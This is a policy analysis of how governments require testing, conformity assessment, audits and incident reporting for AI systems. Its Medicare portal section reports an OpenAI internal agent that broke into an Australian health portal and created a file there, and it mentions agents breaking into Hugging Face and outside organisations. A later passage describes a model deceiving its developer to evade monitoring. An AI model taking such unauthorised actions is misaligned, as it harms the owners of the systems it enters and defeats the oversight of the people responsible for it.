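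Singapore publishes voluntary methods for companies. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, includes a software toolkit and a list of process checks covering eleven principles, among them robustness, fairness and explainability. The software runs technical tests on a company's model, and the company documents what the tests don't cover. A later tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on them. Schwab and colleagues identify AI Verify as one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks.

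AI Verify sets no pass marks, and its makers state that it does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. A company that uses it learns how its model performs and can show customers the report, but the customers have to decide whether the score is good enough. This is a sensible way to develop tests before anyone knows what a good score is, but it produces no information about companies that choose not to test. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of required tests. The government has also promised to test frontier models itself, which is the country's only firm commitment in this area.

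India's 2025 guidelines on AI governance are voluntary, and a committee's proposal for red-teaming and independent audits in finance has not become a rule. In Australia, 13 of the 25 provisions on evaluation come from New South Wales, whose framework binds only state agencies.

### The dispute over thresholds

There are strong reasons to use numbers in law. Companies know what they have to do, the same number applies to favourites and outsiders, and journalists or competitors can notice a breach. Regulators also avoid long arguments with companies that have better lawyers and more engineers. The objections depend on whether the number determines which companies the law covers or which have passed its tests.

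The compute thresholds decide who is covered. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticises the Korean act for "blunt regulatory triggers". The report's Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), puts compute thresholds among the process-based duties that are likely to increase paperwork more than real accountability. A large model trained for weather forecasting might cross the line without being dangerous. (Korea's two extra conditions deal with this problem.)

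Park objects that training is no longer the only source of a model's ability. Newer models improve by using more computation on each answer, which training thresholds don't count. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, giving it much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations. The EU Act's recitals count the operations used to generate such data, and California counts later fine-tuning, but neither can easily cover a developer that trains on the outputs of somebody else's model.

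These problems give good reason to expect compute thresholds to become less accurate, but the case for abolishing them is weaker because the alternatives have worse problems. Under a capability threshold, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk. The operation count is available before a model exists, and the consequences of a wrong classification are fairly mild. A harmless model above the threshold undergoes some unnecessary tests, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it as subject to the same duties. Korea's law has no equivalent power, at least in Article 32, so its higher threshold leaves a larger gap in coverage.

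A wrong pass mark in law is damaging because a system that meets it counts as acceptable. Once a company has met the legal number, it has little commercial reason to go further, and it can point to the result if something goes wrong. Companies will also train for the test, which the Chinese question banks make easy. The test becomes outdated as attackers find new tricks and models gain abilities that the drafters did not consider, but a parliament may need years to amend a statute. In 2024, McCormack and Bendechache found few established metrics for most qualities other than fairness, so lawmakers also had little to write into law.

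Governments can make a number easier to replace by keeping it out of the statute. Korea's threshold is in a decree, the Commission can amend the European one without a new act, and a standards committee can revise the Chinese figures. Park similarly recommends that the law state clearly who owes what to whom, and that international standards supply the details that may change. His account of Korea shows the risk that officials can loosen requirements as quickly as they can tighten them. The ministry used guidelines to exempt companies that merely use AI in their business, and to shift protection from people affected by AI to AI customers, without asking the National Assembly to amend the law.

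Other remedies change the test itself. A regulator can publish the method but keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, and have someone other than the developer write them. It can pair measures so that improving one tends to worsen the other, as China does with refusals. It can also treat a bad score as a reason to investigate and a good score only as permission to continue to the next check. Scores seem to work best as triggers for further checks, because they then need to be only roughly right. Certifying that a system is safe would require a test that accurately measures the harm itself, and nobody has such a test for the most serious risks.

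The following table applies the six questions to the main text or practice on testing in each place. It omits New South Wales, whose framework appears in the first section, and American federal law, for which there is nothing to enter. Several entries under "threshold" look alike but work differently. For example, a regulator can reject a threshold that a company sets for itself in Europe, but not in California.

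| Text or practice | Who must act? | What must they measure? | By what method? | Against what threshold? | Who checks? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Set by the provider, open to challenge | AI Office | Orders; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
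| South Korea: AI act, Article 32 | Companies with systems at or above 10^26 operations that meet two more conditions | Risks over the system's life | Left to the ministry | None in the act | Science ministry | Corrective order; fine up to 30 million won |
| California: SB 53 (New York similar from 2027) | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risk | Described in the developer's own framework | Set by the developer | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
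| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Training data and answers | Sampling from data and question banks | 90%, 95% and others | The company or a hired assessor, then the regulator | No registration |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | No company | Capabilities, safeguards, human uplift | The institute's own tests | None | The institute | Nothing |
| Japan: procurement guideline | Vendors to the government | Items on the check sheets | Checks before release and after major updates | Items on the check sheets | The government as buyer | Loss of the contract |
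| Singapore: AI Verify | Volunteers | Eleven principles | Software tests and process checks | None | The company | Nothing |
| Canada: voluntary code | Signatories | Performance and robustness | Varied tests, including red-teaming | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| India: proposals for finance | Nobody yet | Not settled | Red-teaming and audits | None | Nobody yet | Nothing |

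## Audits, impact scores and certification

When a law requires a test of an AI system, someone has to run it, judge the result and decide whether people may use the system. Governments give this job to one of four parties: the organisation that develops or uses the system, an independent body that the developer pays, a regulator, or a buyer.

Most often, companies and agencies check themselves. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 rely on self-assessment. Only 30 allow an independent third party, and because some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both groups, the number that require one is probably well below 30. Bans on particular uses of AI also rarely provide for outside monitoring. More than half of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset do not say who would monitor compliance. Of the rest, 14 per cent, or about eight, name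 a monitor other than the party that has to obey the ban.

An independent body can issue a certificate, a written statement that a system, process or organisation meets stated criteria. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. A regulator has no commercial interest in the result, but it needs staff, access and legal power. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given its body the power to act. A buyer can refuse to buy, as Japanese ministries can, but this mainly protects the buyer. For example, when an employer buys software to sort job applications, the applicants are the ones who might be wrongly rejected.

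### Three routes through European conformity assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before selling it. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a web page with the text of the relevant article, shows that the route depends on why the system counts as high-risk:

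| Type of system | Example | Who checks before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses | Sorting job applications, scoring exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products with their own safety law | Robot-assisted surgery | Whoever the product law names, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

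Consider a company that sells software for sorting job applications. It would go through these steps:

1. The company decides whether its system is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but a provider may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then record its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to an authority on request.
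2. If the system is high-risk, the company carries out "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, lists three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.
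3. The company signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the system in an EU database.
4. If the company later modifies the system substantially, it repeats the assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the outset do not count.

No outsider has to examine the software during this process. An authority may inspect it later and check it against the documentation.

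The rule is stricter for biometric systems. If no suitable standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, the provider must hire a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has recognised as competent and independent. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality management system afterwards. It can also ask for further tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

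Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, though the paper gives their own views. They found that EU product law offers eight standard procedures, that all eight are available for some products, and that many do not include an audit of the quality management system. In the month the paper appeared, the EU amended Article 43 to require that audit for all these products, which seems to close most of this gap.

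Their other objection still stands. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside check. Custom-made diagnostic software usually needs no such check, even if a mistake could kill a patient, so the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to it either. Medical device law protects patients in other ways, but its drafters decided which devices need outside checks without considering the risks AI might add.

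### Why missing standards held up the law

Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply, and in some cases they can also check themselves instead of using an outside body. Biometrics providers can do this only if they have applied the standards in full, and the same condition applies to some product manufacturers.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the steps that certification depends on. For fairness, a law requires a system to be fair, a standard defines fairness, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and a certifier confirms the result. If the standard is missing, the certifier has to decide what "fair" means, and two certifiers may decide differently. India, by contrast, has a standard for rating fairness, which its Telecommunication Engineering Centre published in 2023 with a certification process,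 but no general AI law that requires anyone to use it.

In Europe, both the standards and the national authorities were late. Without standards, a biometrics provider would have needed a certificate from a notified body, which only a national authority can designate. Some companies might therefore have been legally required to get a certificate that nobody could yet issue.

The EU has since made it easier to become an assessor. A body already approved under a product law can also assess compliance with the AI requirements if it applies for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Its designation covers only the types of AI it is competent to judge. The official list of types has separate codes for systems that process text, images and audio, and one for emerging technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

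A lenient standard would weaken every self-assessment based on it, so it matters who writes the standards and how openly. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened a case on how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts standards for AI, according to the references in Jacobs and colleagues.

### The new dates and the argument over them

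The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms the dates in the table above. These are sixteen months later than the original date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and twelve months later than the original date of 2 August 2027 for products. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, six days before the first original deadline.

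According to the regulation's preamble, the date was postponed because the standards and national authorities were late, and keeping it would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, adds that the postponement should prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The argument is persuasive, because a careful company would have paid for its best guess at compliance and perhaps paid again once the standards appeared, while a careless one would have lost little, since some countries had no authority to check on it.

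Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gained time. The public policy scholar Philip Haynes reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society organisations see a retreat from consumer and human rights, and that big technology companies lobbied for more time.

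The regulation's treatment of older systems supports the second group of critics. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment. The postponement delays the duty by sixteen months and also adds the systems launched during that time to the exempt group. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many private systems may lose their exemption because software changes often, but the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

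The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. The preamble says the Commission should ensure that supporting measures arrive in time, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if those measures are late. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the problem could return if the standards are late again.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government uses a score to decide how much checking a system needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces the score, and publish the results. These are the rules as revised in 2023, and some details may have changed since.

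The questionnaire produces two scores. Questions about risk cover matters such as the kind of decision, the data, the people affected and how hard it would be to undo the effects. Their points add up to the raw impact score. Questions about mitigation ask, for example, whether the department has consulted others, tested its data for bias and given people a way to appeal. If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a share of the highest possible raw score, determines the level:

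| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

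The expert can be an academic, a government specialist or a contractor, among others. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must publish the review or a plain summary of it.

Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit, and assume for simplicity that the maximum risk score is 200 points. The department's answers to the impact assessment score 116 points, or 58 per cent, which falls in Level III. At that level, an expert must review the system, an official must make each final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system's use.

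If the department's mitigation answers earn 39 of the 50 points, or 78 per cent, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. One more point brings it to 80 per cent, which reduces the raw score to 116 × 0.85 = 98.6. That is 49 per cent of the maximum, which is Level II. Peer review is still required, but the software may now refuse a claim without a person making the final decision, and it no longer needs the deputy head's approval.

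The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, when they are cheapest to build in. But it rewards a department for reporting that it has a process, whether or not the process works, and the department that wants the system fills in the form. The Canadian example shows why the New South Wales framework leaves out questions about safeguards. It would be safer to let good mitigation answers reduce paperwork but never remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

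Publication and peer review partly offset this weakness. Anyone can read the published answers and challenge them, and the reviewer has to consider the system itself. However, the reviewer may be a contractor paid by the department. The directive also does not apply to provinces or private companies.

### Checks borrowed from older regimes

Some of the strongest independent checks come from authorities that were not set up to regulate AI. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has a data protection commissioner who already had the power to accredit certification bodies. In 2026 the zone used this power to build what Schwab and colleagues call the most explicit third-party certification scheme among the twenty jurisdictions they cover. The commissioner accredits certifiers, who assess AI systems. The scheme contains only duties to assess. The condition the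 certifiers test, about keeping control of the system, is in data protection regulations from 2023.

This division lets the zone revise the condition without rebuilding the certification scheme, and it lets the scheme start work with a legal basis and a supervisor already in place. But a certificate can establish only that the condition has been met, and the scheme has no authority outside the zone.

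The central bank of the United Arab Emirates relies on its authority over the banks it licenses. In its 2026 guidance, it asks licensed financial institutions to have suitably qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Banks have long checked their suppliers this way, and the guidance extends the practice to AI. The reviewer works for the bank rather than the supplier, which removes one conflict of interest. A supplier that wants the bank's business also has a reason to cooperate.

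A cybersecurity review shows how well a supplier protects its computers and data, but not whether its model treats loan applicants fairly or gives customers accurate advice. Checks borrowed from another regime tend to keep that regime's focus. They bring in outside reviewers quickly, but the state still has to decide what else those reviewers should examine. The unpassed bills in Nigeria and Kenya would go further and have a regulator accredit auditors specifically for AI.

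### Is self-assessment good enough?

The case for self-assessment rests on cost, expertise and speed. A large company can easily pay for an outside assessment, but a start-up might not be able to. The developer knows its system best and already has the data, code and test results. It can also repeat a check as soon as it changes the system, while an outside body may have a queue. Requiring notified bodies to assess every high-risk system before enough of those bodies existed would have kept lawful products off the market, including products safer than the ones they would replace.

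The case against self-assessment is that the developer gains from passing. Many judgements in an assessment are debatable, such as whether the test data resemble real use or whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and even an honest team with a launch date will tend to settle them in its own favour. Nobody else sees the alternatives it rejected. The decision not to treat a system as high-risk is especially vulnerable to this bias, because it lets the developer skip the whole assessment.

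Hiring an outside assessor reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. Providers also choose their notified body, so one known for strictness may lose clients. Accreditation limits the incentive to be lenient, because a body that does poor assessments risks losing its right to carry them out.

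In the European Union, companies that pay for an outside assessment of certain AI systems no longer appear to choose the assessor. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. (Schwab and colleagues say the AI Office performs the assessment itself, but under the published text the Office is responsible for it and notified bodies carry it out.) The company still pays the body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that performs badly. The same arrangement could work for other high-risk systems. It covers few at present because the rule leaves out most AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only listed use that can need an outside body.

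Inspections can also make companies more honest in their self-assessments. Suppose a proper assessment costs a company €200,000 and the fine for skipping it is €10 million. Skipping it pays only if the chance of being caught is below 2 per cent. Inspecting one company in twenty could therefore make skipping the assessment more expensive on average than doing it, but the fine would have no effect without any inspections. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, order it to explain its system and impose daily penalties until it complies, but only for the systems under its supervision. National authorities are responsible for most of the others.

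An independent auditor also cannot make up for a vague requirement. Without an agreed measure of fairness, the auditor can report only that the company has a procedure for considering it. A developer that must meet a precise standard and publish its results may give outsiders more to check than the auditor's certificate would. But where a mistake could kill people or take away their liberty, the likely savings from self-assessment are small compared with the harm, and an outside check is worth paying for even before the standards are complete.

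Under European law, the Commission can extend outside assessment to uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring without a new act of parliament. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. Companies that assess themselves will produce little evidence of their own mistakes, so the Commission will have to rely on inspections, complaints and incident reports to find those mistakes.

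## Duties to report incidents

Tests and assessments before release find only the failures that someone thought to look for. Governments write incident-reporting duties so that they hear about the rest from the company, before victims or journalists tell them. An outsider can check whether a company has met such a duty if the text has four parts:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
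- a trigger, the event that makes a report necessary
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report

Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a duty that lacks any of these parts. This is slightly too strict about deadlines, since a regulator could reasonably decide that a three-month wait breached a standard such as "without undue delay." But the company could contest that decision, whereas a 72-hour limit leaves little to argue about. The EU's data protection law uses both, requiring companies to notify the authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours.

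Most reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that is slow to notice one can report it long after it happened and still comply.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD published definitions in 2024 so that governments could use the same terms. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

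A *serious incident* involves graver forms of the same harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a *serious hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

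Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. If a nurse notices in time, the error is a hazard. If the patient takes the drug and is ill for a day, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident. A rule that covers only serious incidents would require a report only if the patient died, even though the software failed in the same way in all three cases.

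The OECD added a common reporting framework in February 2025. It lists 29 items a report can contain, in eight groups covering subjects such as the harm, the economic setting, the data and the model. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. If several countries adopted it, an analyst could combine their reports and look for the same fault in different places. But the framework binds no company and sets no deadline or penalty, so a government that adopts it still has to write the reporting duty itself. Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions did not legally require AI incident reporting and had no standard categories or procedures for it.

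### The clauses side by side

Schwab and colleagues collected 27 provisions on serious incident reporting, and only three of them state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is the Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts, which gives public bodies 72 hours to report to another part of the same state.

Nineteen of the 27 reporting provisions state no consequence for failing to report. The other eight appear to be three EU provisions backed by fines, two Brazilian ones backed by corrective orders, an Indian one under which an online platform can lose its legal protection for users' content, and two more Indian ones that deliberately separate reporting from punishment. If so, only six of the 27 set a consequence for failing to report.

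The next table adds the United States and China, which are outside that dataset:

| Text | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities, or in some cases the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Fines |
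| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk to the AI Office | A serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay" | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
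| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers to a state office | Close to California's | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China: 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents | Network operators to cyberspace and police authorities | An incident above set levels of damage | One to four hours, depending on the operator | Penalties under existing laws |
| India: 2022 cybersecurity directions | Companies and public bodies to the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In | Listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | Six hours | Fine or imprisonment |
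| South Korea: AI act | Nobody | None | None | None |

The EU's Article 73 is more complete, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The EU's 2026 amendments require some providers to report directly to the AI Office instead.

Article 55(1)(c) already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that have signed the code of practice must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. They can send an initial report and complete it later. These deadlines do not bind companies that have not signed the code.

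California's trigger is much narrower. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

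If nobody is hurt, a developer must report only this kind of deception or a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but the law's fines apply only to larger developers.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It included cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this definition with one close to California's but kept the shorter reporting deadline.

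Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU act. According to Schwab and colleagues, they found that the two laws differ in the kinds of harm they recognise and share three gaps. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The deception clause in SB 53 partly fills the first gap, but its last condition is so demanding that few near misses would qualify.

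### Rules written for other kinds of accident

The Chinese and Indian rules in the table are general cybersecurity law, and their deadlines are the shortest mainly because they deal with attacks that may still be going on. Under the Chinese measures, even the lowest reportable level requires substantial damage, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to tell the authorities about illegal content they discover, which fits the emphasis on content in the country's testing standard.

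Under cybersecurity law, the attacked organisation usually reports the incident, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who won't report it. This works badly when the attacker is a company's AI agent, because the company has the logs and the victim may not have noticed the attack.

Eight of the 27 provisions in the dataset borrow a reporting channel in this way, from rules on financial crime, cyber incidents, health or personal data breaches, and online safety. Borrowing is as quick here as it is for audits, but the reporting duty then covers only the events that trigger the existing rules. Schwab and colleagues point out that a severe AI incident might involve no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, and so trigger no duty to report.

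A government can extend the triggers for a reporting duty to cover AI. Israel's money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion, so that officials can later find the AI cases. CERT-In has also named AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported to it within six hours.

South Korea also uses an existing reporting channel, but only for finance, where voluntary guidelines ask companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could become systemic has happened or may happen. The draft notification for the largest models might add a reporting duty under the AI act, but the government was still consulting on it when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset on 30 July 2026. Unless the ministry has since adopted it with such a duty, a developer in South Korea can have a serious accident without having to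 report it to anyone.

Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions had a binding requirement in force for providers to report serious AI incidents. Australia's guidance called for providers to have reporting procedures but apparently did not specify what should trigger them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, then broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

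| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
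| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have heard | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

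OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It then waited another four weeks to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Initial reports solve this problem by letting a company notify agencies first and explain later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

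A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The company was unaware of the flaw for the first 54 days, so a deadline counted from when it became aware would not have applied yet. Under a 72-hour rule, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and officials then spent several days confirming the flaw before passing the news on. A duty to report to a named office with staff on call would have helped with that part.

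The regimes in the table would mostly have required nothing of OpenAI. California's law would almost certainly not have applied, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far from catastrophic, and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach would probably not have met its final trigger for the same reasons. South Korea's act has no reporting duty. Chinese law would have required the portal's operator to report the breach only if the damage had reached the threshold, which seems unlikely.

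India's rule would have required a public agency in the same position to report within six hours of noticing the breach. The directions do not expressly limit the duty to incidents on the reporter's own computers. An official could therefore try to apply it to a company in OpenAI's position, though the drafters were surely thinking of victims.

The EU comes closest. The breach doesn't fit any of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident very well. But the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI knew on 12 August, the deadline was 17 August. It is unclear whether the breach was serious enough, or whether the act covers an internal model that attacked a computer in Australia. Even if it does, the first report would have gone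 to a regulator, the AI Office in Brussels. Like the other texts, the code includes no general duty to warn the organisation whose system the agent entered.

### What Australian law required, and what the government proposes

Australian law already had several reporting duties, but none fitted this case. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident that affects an asset within 72 hours, or sooner if the effect is more serious. Wotton Kearney's *2025 WK Cyber Reporting Obligations Guide* (2025) puts the fine for failing to notify at A$16,500. This duty falls on the operator, whether or not the Medicare portal counts as such an asset. Businesses must also report a ransomware payment within 72 hours, according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, but nobody paid a ransom. The law encourages other affected organisations to report voluntarily, according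 to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Australia had no AI-specific regulation.

OpenAI's late email therefore seems to have been voluntary. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, advises organisations to rely on contracts, security measures and incident planning until the law catches up. Contracts help a developer's customers but do little for an organisation that has no dealings with the company whose agent breaks into its systems.

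The government had started to address the gap before the public knew of the breach. On 18 September, a day before news of the breach had reached all the central bodies, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described draft national rules for AI companies and data centres that included a duty to report incidents.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not pick up a novel incident like this one. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, to be reported within a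 set time.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to assess risks, secure their systems, accept outside evaluation of their models and report incidents to the government. The government plans to legislate in 2027 and promises "significant penalties".

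The plan outlines the addressee and the consequence but leaves the other two parts open. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date. The trigger will be the hardest part to draft. Unlike California's definition, "misaligned behaviour" would have covered the Medicare breach regardless of the damage, but it could also cover a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short.

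### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission can ask for information without waiting for an incident report. It first used its new powers to enforce the AI Act in August 2026, when it demanded details of cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the act. This suggests the reporting duty has some effect, although the break-in was so prominent that OpenAI might have told the EU anyway.

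In September, a Commission spokesperson said that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

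The Commission then also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the reporting duty had worked well, the Commission would already have known the answers to the first two questions. It may have had to ask because some incidents fell below the reporting threshold, because the companies read the act more narrowly than it does, or because they failed to report. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

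On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Information requests let a regulator ask about things that the drafters of a rule did not foresee, such as whether models are getting harder to monitor. But officials have to know roughly what to ask about, so a request is a poor way to learn of an incident that only the developer has seen. Officials sent these requests after incidents that had made headlines around the world.

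### How wide the trigger should be

Companies and some regulators prefer narrow triggers because of the burden of reporting, the noise it creates and the liability it can bring.

The burden of reporting is the weakest of these reasons when the duty applies only to developers of the largest models, because they have security teams and already investigate such events. It is a better reason for exempting a small firm that uses someone else's model.

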